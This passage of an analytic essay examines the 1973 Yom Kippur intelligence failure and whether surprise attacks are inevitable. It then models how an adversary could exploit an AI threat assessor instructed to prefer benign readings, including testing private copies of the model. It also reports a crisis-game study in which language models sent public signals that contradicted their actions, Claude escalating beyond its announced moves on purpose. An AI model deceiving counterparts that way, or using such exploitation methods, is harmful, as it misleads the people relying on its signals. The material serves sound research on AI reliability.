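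Israel began calling up its reserves that morning but still lost part of the time it had gained. It expected the attack about four hours later than it came. Bar-Joseph blames General Shmuel Gonen, who commanded the southern front, for refusing to move his tanks into position before 4 p.m. Gat writes that commanders feared Egypt would take such a move for preparations to attack. The same concern had kept Soviet troops from firing at German aircraft in June 1941. It persisted in Israel even though the country had by then been told plainly that war would start that day.

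### Precautions that did not depend on the assessment

Israel's response was better than its assessment. At a general staff meeting on 24 September, Dayan heard that the Syrian build-up endangered Israeli villages on the Golan. He said losing even two or three of them would be an unprecedented catastrophe, and the army began to send reinforcements. By 6 October it had increased its tanks there from 77 to 177 according to Gat, or to 188 according to Bar-Joseph.

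Dayan explained his reasoning on 3 October. Egypt was a dangerous enemy, but the canal and the desert stood in its way and there were no Israeli villages nearby. Jordan's border had villages and no real obstacle, but Jordan was not a threat. Only on the Golan did Israel have a dangerous enemy, nearby villages and nothing to stop an advance. He was judging how much harm would follow if Aman was wrong, which did not require him to believe that Syria was about to attack.

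Elazar acted similarly on 5 October, when the new photographs led him to order the army's highest alert since 1967 and send all its regular combat units to the fronts, even though Aman still considered war unlikely. Gat believes the Golan would have fallen without the extra tanks, Marwan's warning and the next morning's call-up.

### The listening devices

Israeli leaders also felt safe because, alongside the Concept, they believed that Aman would know in time if Egypt decided to attack. Zeira had promised the cabinet in April that he would give several days' notice. He was relying mainly on what Israelis called the special means of collection, two secret listening devices planted on Egyptian communications lines near the canal. One of them, installed in February 1973, ran on a nuclear battery and could have operated continuously for years. The devices could pick up communications between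 headquarters in Cairo and the army in the field, and Zeira regarded them as his insurance in case the Concept was wrong.

The listening devices were switched off in the days before the war. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Missing Signal*, a similar device had fallen into Egyptian hands a few months earlier, and officials wanted to avoid exposing the rest. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* adds that from June the army ran them only for a few hours every few weeks, to check that they worked, and that Zeira alone could order their full use. Senior officers urged him to give that order in the first days of October, but he refused.

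Meir, Dayan and Elazar did not know this. In *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013), Bar-Joseph set out the evidence and described a breakdown in communication among Israel's leaders about whether the devices were operating. In his later article he holds Zeira responsible, saying that Zeira let them think the devices were on and had picked up nothing alarming. Raz, in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, examines whether Zeira misled them deliberately. Whatever his motives, the effect on their judgement was the same. A minister who put the chance of war at 30 per cent and trusted the devices to detect nine attacks in ten would have lowered his estimate to about 4 per cent on hearing that they had detected nothing. He should have kept it at 30 per cent, because the devices were off.

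Zeira's caution had some basis, because a source that Egypt discovered would be useless in a later crisis. But his decision shows that the Concept affected the collection of evidence as well as its interpretation. He thought war was very unlikely, so he saw little to gain from turning on the devices, and while they were off they produced no evidence against his opinion.

### The Agranat Commission and its critics

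After the war, the government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. It traced the failure to Aman's persistent belief in the Concept and recommended removing Zeira, Bandman and the head of Aman's research department from their posts. According to *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025), the commission also held that Aman's dominance had been a primary cause, because no other agency could offer the government a competing assessment. The commission proposed an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, new analysis units in Mossad and a stronger one in the foreign ministry, with Aman concentrating on military matters.

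Some later critics think the commission put too much of the blame on intelligence. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) holds the military leadership equally to blame, since it too failed to notice that Sadat's strategy had changed. On this view, warning requires understanding what kind of war the enemy wants, and a single "golden piece of evidence" about the date cannot replace that understanding. Bar-Joseph's account of the final hours also suggests that intelligence was not solely to blame, because Gonen had a warning and did not use it.

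Others object that the commission hardly examined how Aman's analysts reasoned. Itai Brun, a scholar and former intelligence officer, argues that they generalised from past Egyptian behaviour and had no method for testing rival explanations. In a Hebrew paper on surprise and framing, Yoni Hertz traces the failures of 1973 and 2023 to this interpretive style of analysis. He doubts that the control department, a unit set up to challenge Aman's assessments from outside the main research process, can correct it.

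Most of the reforms did not last. Aman resisted them, and Zamir thought that ministers in the next government did not want the prime minister to gain so much authority over intelligence. In his reply to Gat, *Strategic Surprise: Following Professor Azar Gat's Article* (2025), Avner Barnea writes that the first intelligence adviser resigned after a year because he lacked resources and cooperation, and that nobody replaced him. Barnea concludes that Israel implemented none of the recommended changes. Roll is less critical and thinks competing analysis grew somewhat over the years, though Aman remained the leading voice.

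Aman may also have overcorrected. When Sadat flew to Israel in 1977 to begin peace talks, it still thought the visit might be part of a deception. Amos Yadlin, who later headed the directorate, said in 2013 that the trauma had made analysts hesitant and too focused on warning of war for several decades. Nizamis goes further and directly links 1973 to what he considers an exaggerated view of the Iranian threat before the American and Israeli strikes of February 2026. He calls his findings about 2026 provisional, and the link is hard to establish because so many other things influenced that decision. The 1977 episode is simpler. It suggests that the failure made Aman quicker to suspect a threat more than it improved its ability to recognise changes in Sadat's strategy, since its analysts had missed his turn to war and were then slow to recognise his turn to peace.

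### Giving the evidence to GPT

In 2023 Brun and Shwartz-Altshuler tried to find out how a language model would have interpreted the evidence. Their paper *Yom Kippur War* reports three series of about ten simulations each, based on the intelligence available before Pearl Harbor, the intelligence from 1973, and an invented case in which a missile was fired at Israel from Syria. They replaced the names of countries and organisations with fictional ones so that GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, would be less likely to use information about the real events from its training. They then supplied raw intelligence in stages and asked the model to interpret it. They varied the set-up between runs, for instance by adding irrelevant information.

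Given the 1973 evidence, GPT judged war increasingly likely and recommended immediate defensive measures, but it never predicted that war would start the next day. The researchers were most impressed by how readily it pointed out when a report contradicted an expert's opinion. It did this in both directions, and lowered its estimate after reassuring reports even when the expert was alarmed. The researchers compared its performance to that of an analyst with several years' experience.

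The result is encouraging, but it can't establish that the model would have been a better threat assessor than Aman. The account published by the Israel Democracy Institute calls the study preliminary. All ten runs cover the same crisis, so they test the model on only one attack. More important, the researchers do not report how the model responded to comparable evidence from a year when no war followed. Rivera and colleagues found that models from the same period as the one tested tended to escalate from almost any starting point. A model with that tendency would have recommended defensive measures in October 1973, and quite possibly during every earlier Tahrir exercise. If the files from those exercises survive, they would make a good control.

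The model may also have recognised the war despite the changed names, since few wars begin with a surprise attack on two fronts against a small country that depends on its reserves, and books about this one were surely in the training data. The researchers checked for familiarity with the events, but a resemblance could affect the model's answer even if the model didn't mention it. Hindsight could also have influenced the choice of evidence, because whoever prepares a simulation already knows which reports mattered, while real analysts received them among thousands of others.

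The study also did not test a benign-reading policy. GPT was not instructed to presume that Egypt was only holding exercises, and nobody's career depended on its answer. A closer test would run the model with and without the Concept as a standing instruction, on both the 1973 evidence and the earlier exercises. GPT's willingness to contradict an expert is some evidence that it would have resisted the instruction, but the studies of system prompts and code review are stronger evidence that it would have warned less.

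### Whether surprise is inevitable

The disasters of 1941 and 1973 show how a fixed expectation can lead people to explain away good evidence, but they do not show how often this happens. Historians study them, as they study Pearl Harbor, because warning failed, so a miss rate calculated from such cases would always be 100 per cent. The Concept had also produced correct assessments for several years, when Sadat threatened war but did not start one.

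Gokarn (2025), in *The Victims of Success*, tries to avoid this problem by comparing two failures, 1973 and the Hamas attack of 2023, with a success, Israel's intelligence before the 1967 war. He concludes that complacency after earlier victories best explains the failures. That explanation fits 1973 well, but three cases are too few to separate complacency from everything else that differed between them. Israel also carried out the surprise attack in 1967, so its success was in gathering intelligence about a target, which is a different task from noticing that it had become one.

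Gat lists 13 attempts to achieve surprise at the start of a war in the twentieth century, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. He maintains that the list is complete and that every attempt succeeded. If so, explanations based on the personality of someone like Zeira or the structure of an agency are much weaker, because countries with very different people and institutions were all surprised.

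Gat anticipates the objection that attackers who lose surprise may call off the attack, which would keep their failures off the list. He answers that historians know the century's wars too well to have overlooked many failed attempts, and that a perfect record among the attacks that did go ahead is still astonishing. The second point is weak, because an attacker who can watch the other side's preparations will tend to go ahead only when surprise still looks possible, so a high success rate is to be expected. Attacks prevented by warning leave little trace, because the records show only an exercise that ended.

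The list may also be incomplete. Pakistan opened its full-scale war with India in December 1971 with air strikes on Indian airfields. India had expected them and protected its aircraft, and the strikes did little damage. Gat could reply that fighting had already begun in East Pakistan, but the list would then depend heavily on how one defines the start of a war. Even if the 13 cases were a fair sample, 13 successes in a row would be statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 20 per cent.

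Barnea's counter-examples are weaker. He cites Mossad's forecast of the fall of the Shah of Iran and an Israeli warning about a plot to destroy the al-Aqsa Mosque, neither of which concerned an attack by one state on another. He also cites the warning before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which Gat had already named as an exception and which falls outside the century Gat considers. Gat also denies having said that surprise is nearly inevitable. He thinks warning comes in degrees, as the reinforcement of the Golan showed, and that a country should keep enough forces in place to avoid total disaster if no warning comes.

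Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable. He thought the worst mistakes usually came from the leaders who used intelligence rather than the people who collected it. Evidence about an enemy's plans is ambiguous, busy leaders interpret it through what they already believe, and every remedy has drawbacks. A more sensitive warning system, for example, produces more false alarms, which in time make people less responsive to warnings. He concluded that reforms could help only slightly and that governments should prepare to survive some failures. An article on the 2023 attack from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes the near inevitability of surprise as conventional wisdom, though with competing schools of thought.

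Signal detection theory supports the modest version of this claim. Because the curves overlap, an assessor who doesn't warn constantly will miss some attacks. But the theory gives no reason to think the miss rate is high or that nobody can lower it. In 1973 Zeira could have turned on the listening devices, sent the Iraqi telegram to Elazar and told ministers that his officers disagreed. These steps would have had few drawbacks apart from the risk to the devices. Betts could answer that another crisis would have exposed other faults. That is probably true, but it is compatible with almost any record of success.

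The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 is good evidence for his pessimism about reform. Israel had spent 50 years studying its 1973 failure, yet its leaders again relied on a fixed belief, this time that Israeli power deterred Hamas. A 2024 study from IDA, an American defence research institute, found that they rejected reports that contradicted this belief. Aman had obtained versions of the Hamas plan in 2018 and 2022. About two months before the attack, an officer noticed that Hamas's training resembled the plan, but the officer's superior dismissed the possibility of a broad assault as not serious.

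The failures of 1973 and 2023 also differed. Bar-Joseph considers 1973 almost entirely a failure of judgement, since Israel had excellent information about Egypt's intentions. In 2023 Israel had Hamas's plan but no direct evidence that Hamas had decided to carry it out, and it had neglected human agents in Gaza for years. Roll adds that no senior figure in 2023 had been arguing for the alternative, whereas Zamir had in 1973. Israel's precautions were also worse in 2023. Its security service had arranged for Israeli SIM cards to reach Hamas, so that their activation would reveal preparations for a ground attack. Hamas activated them in the hours before it struck, but no senior commander put the border troops on alert.

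## How an adversary can use a known benign-reading policy

Germany in 1941 and Egypt in 1973 both gave innocent explanations for their troop movements that suited what the other side already believed. They had to work out those beliefs from outside. An adversary who knew that a threat assessor had standing instructions to prefer innocent explanations would have less to work out, and could plan an attack around them. The argument that it would gain by doing so has four premises:

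- The adversary can learn that the policy exists and roughly how it works.
- It can shape the evidence that the assessor sees.
- It gains more from surprise than it pays for masking.
- Neither the assessor nor its operator corrects for the deception.

### Learning the policy

An adversary can infer the policy from a government's behaviour. If the government lets several threatening exercises pass without mobilising, the adversary learns something about the government's threshold for warning. Officials may also reveal the policy on purpose, since a government that adopts it partly to reassure an adversary has to tell the adversary about it.

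However, the government may have stayed calm because good sources told it that the exercises were harmless. A rival that took this calm as evidence of a high threshold would be planning a surprise attack on an opponent well placed to see it coming. Even with a copy of the written instruction, the rival could not tell how much it changes the assessor's warnings, since models responded so differently to the same text in the code-review tests.

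### Shaping the evidence

*Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) applied psychological research to military deception and concluded that reinforcing what a target believes is far easier than changing it. American intelligence officials call this Magruder's principle and put it first in a list of ten maxims on deception. People tend to see what they expect and to fit new information into the picture they already have. Intelligence reports also arrive a few at a time, so no single report may be strong enough to overturn that picture, and analysts rarely review them all together. An American review of the 1973 failure found that analysts had hastily compared each day's reports with those of the day before.

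Even a deliberate effort can fail to make a target doubt a story it has accepted. In the Second World War, British intelligence tried to discredit one of the German agents it controlled so that the others would look more reliable. The Germans kept trusting him, however suspiciously the British made him behave.

Heuer supports his conclusion with Barton Whaley's survey of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91 per cent of the cases in which someone attempted it, and 79 per cent of the cases exploited what the target already believed. Some warning leaked in every case, so deception can succeed despite leaks. But the figures are weak evidence that reinforcing a belief works better than changing one. If both percentages refer to the same cases, deceptions that went against the target's beliefs must have succeeded at least 57 per cent of the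 time. The survey also has the same selection problem as Gat's list of surprise attacks.

An attacker cannot shape all the evidence an assessor sees. Jervis distinguished signals, which a state can easily send whatever it intends, from indices, which would take too great a sacrifice to fake or are too much a part of the state to be faked. Snyder notes in *Robert Jervis* that scholars now usually call these cheap talk and costly signals. In the border exercise, the rival's announcement is a signal. Sending its bridging equipment back to a depot 500 kilometres away would be an index, because the rival could not then cross the river the next morning. A careful assessor gives announcements little weight and looks for indices. A benign-reading policy undermines this practice if it lets a plausible announcement count as an explanation.

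The wording of the policy can also reduce how much an attacker has to hide. Suppose an attack would produce four strong signs, and the assessor is allowed to infer hostile intent only from three or more. The attacker then has to hide or explain away only two. A single cover story, such as an exercise, may explain several signs.

Heuer points out that deceivers tend to overestimate how clearly the target will understand the messages they plant, because they know what the messages are supposed to mean. The target has other worries and other information, and may miss the point entirely. A missed message matters much less when the target would have believed the story anyway than when the deceiver has to change the target's mind, so a benign-reading policy leaves the attacker more room for error.

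### What masking does to the hit rate

In the worked example, the assessor had a d′ of 1.5, and the instruction raised its threshold from 0.75 to 1.5. Suppose the attacker masks its preparations well enough to halve d′ to 0.75. Harmless crises look the same, so the false-alarm rates do not change.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Hit rate without masking | Hit rate with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
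| 0.75 (neutral) | 23% | 77% | 50% |
| 1.5 (steered) | 7% | 50% | 23% |

Masking and steering together reduce the hit rate from 77 to 23 per cent. Steering lowers the rate by 27 percentage points whether or not the attacker masks. Masking makes the assessor worse, but the instruction still prevents as many false alarms, and adds as many missed attacks, as it does without masking.

Under the threshold formula, masking by the attacker may even justify more steering. If a miss is 32 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best threshold rises from 1.5 to about 1.9 once the attacker masks, because weaker evidence shifts the 99-to-1 odds against an attack by less. The higher threshold is correct if 10 crises in 1,000 will end in attack whatever the assessor does. The case against a known benign-reading policy therefore depends on the policy affecting how many crises end in attack.

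### When an attack pays

Let G be what the attacker gains if it achieves surprise, and L what it loses if the other side has warning and is ready. If the assessor's hit rate is H, and its government acts on every warning, the attack pays on average when

(1 − H) × G > H × L

which is the same as

H < G ÷ (G + L)

A state that would lose twice as much from a failed surprise as it would gain from a successful one should attack only if the hit rate is below one third. In the table, the hit rate is 50 per cent with either masking or steering alone, so the state does better not to attack. With both, the hit rate is 23 per cent, and attacking brings an average gain of about 0.32 × G before subtracting the resources spent on masking. That gain measures exploitability, since the attacker gets it only because of the policy.

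The base rate therefore depends on the policy. Suppose that, besides the 10 crises in which the rival will attack regardless, there are 20 in which it makes this calculation, and that all the attackers mask. With the neutral threshold, the 20 stay peaceful and the assessor misses 5 of the 10 attacks. With the steered threshold, the 20 also become attacks, and the assessor misses 23 of the 30. The instruction still prevents about 160 false alarms, but it adds 18 missed attacks instead of 2.7. It now does net harm if a miss is more than about 9 times as bad as a false alarm, compared with 58 times in the earlier calculation. The new figure still leaves out the harm from the additional attacks that the assessor does warn of.

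All these numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. A threshold just under 1.18 would keep the hit rate against masked attacks above one third, so the 20 crises would stay peaceful, and it would still cut the false-alarm rate from 23 to 12 per cent. A modest benign-reading policy could therefore reduce false alarms without making an attack worthwhile for the rival. But the operator does not know the rival's G and L, and a small error in estimating either could lead it to set the threshold too high.

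Uncertainty also restrains the attacker. An attacker that did not know whether the assessor was neutral or steered would have to be more than about 61 per cent sure that it was steered for a masked attack to be worthwhile. This calculation would not deter some leaders. Hitler would have invaded in 1941 whatever hit rate he expected. For others, the chance of losing surprise may decide whether they go to war.

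Masking an attack often takes little effort. In 1990, Iraq assembled a large army on the Kuwaiti border, where American satellites could easily see it. According to Gat's INSS article, the United States, Kuwait and Israeli military intelligence all took the deployment for a threat meant to win concessions over a disputed oil field. Iraq did not have to hide its army because a bluff was already so plausible.

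The greater harm to the attacker may come later. After one attack under cover of an exercise, neighbours will treat the next exercise as a possible attack, and the attacker will lose a way of reassuring them when it does want peace. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, remarks that deception makes a relationship less trusting and more hostile. This loss of trust will matter little to a state that expects to win everything it wants in one war.

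### Saving the deception for a large prize

An adversary who finds a weakness in an assessor can usually exploit it with full effect only once. Axelrod studied this problem for several means of surprise, including double agents, broken codes and sudden changes of military routine. Using one risks revealing it, so its owner has to decide whether to use it now or wait for a more important occasion.

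Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to secret flaws in an enemy's computers. They called the chance that a resource survives being used its stealth, S, and the chance that it survives a year without use its persistence, P. The owner uses the resource whenever the stakes reach a threshold, T. If q is the chance that they do so in a given year, A is their average size when they do, and w is the value of a gain next year relative to one now, the resource is worth

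V = qA ÷ [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)]

The owner chooses the T that maximises V. Low stealth, high persistence, and stakes that are usually small but occasionally enormous each favour waiting.

Knowledge of a benign-reading policy fits this description well. A government that has suffered a surprise attack will probably abandon the policy, so stealth is close to zero. If nothing goes wrong, the policy may stay in force for years. A war over the port would matter far more than most border incidents. Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, w is 0.9, and an unexploited policy has a 90 per cent chance of lasting the year. Under the formula, the adversary does best to wait for stakes of 16 or 32, and so to do nothing in two years out of three.

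An operator who reviewed the policy during those quiet years would correctly find that it had prevented many false alarms and missed nothing. But that record would be almost no help in predicting how the policy would perform in the crisis the adversary was waiting for. Axelrod similarly warned that leaders may be most overconfident in predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. The model is limited because it treats the stakes as a matter of chance. A state that can start a crisis when it likes has some control over the stakes and may not have to wait so long.

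### Whether the assessor corrects for deception

An ideal assessor would compare how often a rival planning an attack would announce an exercise with how often a rival planning only an exercise would. If the two rates are equal, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the estimated probability of an attack. An assessor that reasoned this way about every item could not be misled by signals that are easy to fake, although good masking would still leave it with less evidence.

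Game theory partly supports this assessor. When two sides have directly opposed interests and both reason perfectly, the target ignores any message that takes no effort or resources to send, so lying achieves nothing. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, asked why states nevertheless lie in war, starting from the Allied feint toward Calais before the Normandy landings. In his model, some players reason perfectly and others are less sophisticated strategically. In some versions, the rational players exploit the less sophisticated ones but are never fooled. In others, the rational players make their choices unpredictable, which also protects the less sophisticated ones.

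That protection depends on the liar not knowing which kind of opponent it faces. A naive assessor is fairly safe if liars think it may be shrewd. But if they know it has been instructed to accept innocent explanations, they know it is naive, at least until its operator changes the instruction.

Psychological experiments suggest that people have trouble correcting their own judgments. Heuer describes an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first estimate, in which the bias persisted even after researchers had shown people that they had it and urged them to avoid it. In another experiment, people tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and were given false feedback on how well they had done. They kept believing they were good or bad at the task even after the researchers told them the feedback was false. In the same way, analysts who learn that a source was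 planted may keep the impression it gave them. Cynthia Grabo, a specialist in strategic warning whom Bruce (2020) quotes, thought that even the most expert analysts could sometimes be as vulnerable to deception as novices.

Telling analysts to be alert to deception may not help much. Heuer argues that it makes them more sceptical of all the evidence, so they fall back on what they already believed. If the deceiver is reinforcing those beliefs, the true reports will look the most suspicious. If an operator added "be alert to deception" to a benign-reading instruction, a model might similarly reject evidence of hostile intent as planted. But Heuer's subjects were people, and a language model could respond differently.

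The defender has more control over this premise than over the other three. It is also the hardest of the four to judge from outside, because a rival cannot tell whether a government has quietly corrected for deception.

### The Israeli attack on Iran in June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, missile forces and senior commanders. American and Iranian negotiators had planned to meet in Oman two days later for a sixth round of talks on Iran's nuclear programme.

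Nobody disputes the timing, but the evidence of deliberate deception comes mainly from Israeli officials who spoke to reporters afterwards, often anonymously. As officials on the winning side, they also had a motive to present luck as planning. They said Israel had encouraged the impression that it would not attack before the talks, for instance by spreading word that senior envoys would soon meet the American negotiator. Some claimed that President Trump's public objections to an attack were part of the plan. The American government did not confirm this, and its secretary of state called the attack unilateral.

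Officials close to Iran's leadership gave reporters an account that fits the Israeli one. They said they had prepared for an attack in case the talks failed, but did not expect one before the talks took place. They read reports of an imminent strike as pressure to make concessions. There were public signs that an attack could come sooner. That week the United States withdrew staff from its embassy in Baghdad, and Trump's 60-day deadline for a deal passed.

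Iran regarded Israel as a likely attacker and had no general policy of trusting it. Its benign reading covered only the next few days, because it believed that talks had to fail before an attack, much as Stalin believed that an ultimatum had to come first. That narrow belief was enough to make Iran lose the benefit of warning signs it had already noticed. Israel could exploit the belief without learning a secret instruction, since most observers would have guessed that an attack was less likely with talks two days away.

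The two governments that arranged the talks may have wanted an agreement and not meant them as a trick, and Israel may simply have struck when Iran was least prepared. This makes little difference to an assessor, because genuine evidence of one government's peaceful intentions can still provide cover for another's attack. An instruction to give weight to diplomacy would not distinguish one government's intentions from the other's.

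### What changes when the assessor is an AI model

Human warning offices contain people who disagree. Several Israeli officers expected war in October 1973, and a deceiver could not count on fooling all of them. Copies of one model with the same instructions are likely to make the same mistake. Suppose three offices each have a hit rate of 50 per cent. If their errors are independent, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will warn of an attack. If they all use the same model on the same evidence, the chance stays close to 50 per cent, and three matching reports may look like confirmation. Independent errors would also raise the chance of at least one false alarm, from 7 to 19 per cent at the steered threshold. Human offices are never fully independent either, because analysts read each other's work and share assumptions.

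An adversary can also study some models directly, by downloading an open-weight one or buying access from a company. Egypt could learn how Israeli analysts would interpret a large exercise only by holding one and watching. A state with its own copy of the assessor's model could test how it interprets events many times without the other side noticing. In Axelrod's terms, testing a means of surprise normally risks revealing it, and a private copy removes most of that risk.

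The adversary can learn only a limited amount this way. It would not have the secret reports that the real assessor receives, or know how officials use the assessor's output. It might not have the exact instruction either, and findings from a copy with slightly different wording might not transfer. But instructions do leak, and more people see them as more offices, contractors and allies use the same system. Researchers have now run some experiments to test how far models learn to exploit each other's restraint.

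An AI assessor's main advantage is that its operator can change the instruction overnight. Israel's analysts took years to form the Concept, and a year of contrary evidence did not dislodge it. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, frequent changes lower the persistence of what the adversary has learned. If the chance that the policy survives a year falls from 90 to 50 per cent in the example above, the value of knowing about it falls by nearly a third, from 17.4 to 12.0. But frequent changes could also lead the adversary to exploit the policy sooner. It should now act at stakes of 8 instead of waiting for 16, because its knowledge may soon be useless.

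Officials also have to decide to change the instruction, and they have no reason to do so if the benign readings it produces lead them to believe relations are calm. A new instruction only helps if it moves the threshold as intended, and an operator who changes the instruction every few months will have little time to check that.

### Exploiting an assessor that expects attack

An adversary can also exploit a policy of preferring hostile readings. It can provoke warnings with harmless activity, make the other side pay for each mobilisation, and attack once that side's leaders have stopped responding. Heuer describes this as a way to deceive watch officers, whose training makes them overestimate the chance of whatever they are watching for. It is hard to persuade them that nothing is happening, but an adversary can easily provoke several false alarms, which make their next warning less credible.

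Suppose the assessor in the worked example had a threshold of 0, and a rival staged ten feints that looked just like unmasked preparations for an attack. The feints would produce about nine warnings, compared with five at the steered threshold of 1.5. Repetition would not make the model issue fewer warnings, but reservists would tire of responding to them, and ministers would have to explain the expense.

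Hostile readings also give a rival that wants only security a reason to strike first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined how a small initial chance of attack could grow as each side considers what the other fears. If the rival knows that the assessor will probably mistake its next exercise for an attack, it may strike rather than wait for the neighbour's response. A third state that wanted the two to fight could heighten the alarm with false evidence, as Stalin suspected Britain of doing in 1941.

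An assessor can also be too quick to see deception. Heuer argues that deception is an appealing explanation because it makes confusing events look planned, and that almost any evidence can fit it. The assessor can read an honest gesture as a trick, and a lack of suspicious evidence as a sign that the trick is a good one. Heuer cites the CIA's long uncertainty about Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet defector whom the agency suspected of being a plant and imprisoned for more than three years. Israeli intelligence also wrongly suspected deception when Sadat visited Jerusalem in 1977. A rival that wants peace may be able to convince such an assessor only by giving up something it would need in a war.

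A state that doesn't want a war can still exploit a hostile-reading policy by repeating feints, which take few resources. To exploit a benign-reading policy fully, a state has to be willing to attack. Few are, but one successful attack can do more harm than years of needless mobilisation. Jervis did much to show how hostile misreadings cause conflict, but Snyder observes that he did not conclude that adopting benign policies unilaterally was a simple solution. Real conflicts of interest often exist alongside misperceptions, and a rival can plan around a fixed instruction to favour either benign or hostile readings.

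## What happened when language models faced deceptive opponents

So far, the argument that an adversary could exploit a known policy of benign readings has rested on theory and the history of human governments. Some experiments have tested language models against opponents that misled them. In crisis games, researchers can compare what a model expected its opponent to do with what the opponent did. In cyber-defence experiments, they know which events belonged to attacks, so they can count misses, which most of the escalation studies could not do. None of these experiments told a military threat assessor to presume benign intent, so they provide only indirect evidence.

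### A tournament of nuclear crises

Payne had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. State Alpha had better technology and 1,944 warheads, while State Beta had 347 warheads and a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

On every turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility. It then forecast the opponent's next action, and finally chose a public signal announcing what it would do and a private action that could differ from the signal. Both sides moved simultaneously and saw each other's choices only afterwards. They could also consult a record of the opponent's last five turns, which showed whether each action had matched its signal. Serious betrayals stayed on the record for longer.

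Each of the 30 possible actions had a value on an escalation ladder, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions. Complete surrender was −95, a return to pre-crisis positions was 0, a full-scale conventional assault was 80, a first tactical nuclear strike was 450 and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. The side that chose the higher-valued action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two values, and a large enough lead ended the game.

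The models had to write down a forecast before acting, so the tournament measured their expectations separately from their responses. In the table, a positive bias means opponents were more aggressive than the model forecast.

| Model | Won–lost, no deadline | Won–lost, deadline | Average forecast error | Average bias | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 85 | −6 | 6% |
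| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 97 | +43 | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 149 | −55 | 8% |

GPT-5.2 was the model most biased toward benign readings. About 30 of its roughly 280 forecasts were at least 200 points too low, a bigger gap than that between a conventional assault and a demonstration nuclear explosion. The 43-point bias is an average over the whole tournament, though Payne associates it mainly with the games that had no deadline.

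Gemini, by contrast, usually overestimated its opponents' aggression, but it still made serious underestimates slightly more often than Claude did. Its forecasts were the least accurate of the three, and an assessor that tends to overestimate threats will still miss attacks if it is poor at telling when one is coming.

### Restraint without a deadline

Nine of the games had no time limit other than a 40-turn maximum. GPT-5.2 played four of these against other models and lost them all, three to Claude and one to Gemini. Its average action was 78 on the ladder, compared with 187 for Claude and 183 for Gemini. It announced mild actions and usually carried them out. According to Payne, its opponents believed it and concluded that they could safely escalate.

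Claude's signals were more deceptive. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. Between 200 and 500 points, 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced, as were 60 per cent of those above 500 points. Its opponents never adjusted, although the evidence was in the records they consulted each turn. In one game, GPT-5.2 lasted until turn 40, when Claude announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) but instead threatened to destroy major cities (850).

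GPT-5.2 explained this behaviour as innocent, writing that Claude either failed to anticipate how others would interpret its choices or could not control its own escalation. But Claude's private notes suggest that it exceeded its signals on purpose. Payne calls GPT-5.2's error "projection", because it valued consistency and did not consider that an opponent might choose to be inconsistent. The Israeli analysts who attributed Syria's build-up to fear or revenge made a similar error, since they too found a motive that fitted the activity without implying a plan.

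Misreading was only part of the problem, because GPT-5.2 sometimes assessed its position well. In one game, it noted that Claude was probably treating restraint as weakness, but carried on as before. Payne suspects that training on human ratings had taught the model to avoid aggressive answers, but he could not test this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, better forecasts alone would not have been enough, because the training also affected how the model responded.

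This restraint was only relative. An average of 78 is close to the value of a full-scale conventional assault, though a few high actions may have pulled the average up. No model in any game chose one of the ladder's eight conciliatory options, which ranged from symbolic gestures to surrender. The rules also favoured escalation. Both sides lost forces in heavy fighting, but territory decided the winner and went to whoever chose the higher action, so a player who kept choosing lower actions was bound to fall behind. GPT-5.2's four defeats show how opponents can exploit restraint when escalation is rewarded, but not how often real states benefit from escalating.

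The same restraint worked well against an opponent that shared it. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. When Claude played itself, both sides were using nuclear weapons by turn 4 and the game was over by turn 7. These are single games, but they fit Jervis's two models. Restraint prevented a spiral between two cautious players and invited aggression from a player looking for an advantage.

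### Strikes near the deadline

The other 12 games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 to 200, while Claude's and Gemini's hardly changed. GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games against other models, including all three against Claude.

GPT-5.2's opponents had usually watched it hold back for most of the game. In a contest over mineral deposits, Claude observed that GPT-5.2 had carried out major conventional operations five turns in a row, as announced, and predicted that it would continue. On the last turn, GPT-5.2 launched a limited nuclear strike and won. In a 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not acted on it, which Claude took as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. Claude expected a demonstration explosion at most, but GPT-5.2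 threatened Claude's cities and won the game.

Gemini made the same mistake in two games. In one, it correctly wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but it still forecast only another threat. An instruction to list hostile explanations beside innocent ones would not have helped, because Gemini had already listed the right explanation and given it too little weight.

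Claude and Gemini, the threat assessors in these games, misread a record of restraint much as Israel misread a record of peaceful exercises. They inferred benign intent from the opponent's behaviour, which is normally good practice, without having been told to presume it. The inference failed because the opponent's incentives changed as the deadline approached. While many turns remained, a player had reason to avoid provoking retaliation, but by the last turn a losing player had nothing left to protect. An assessor that anticipated this change would have given less weight to five quiet turns.

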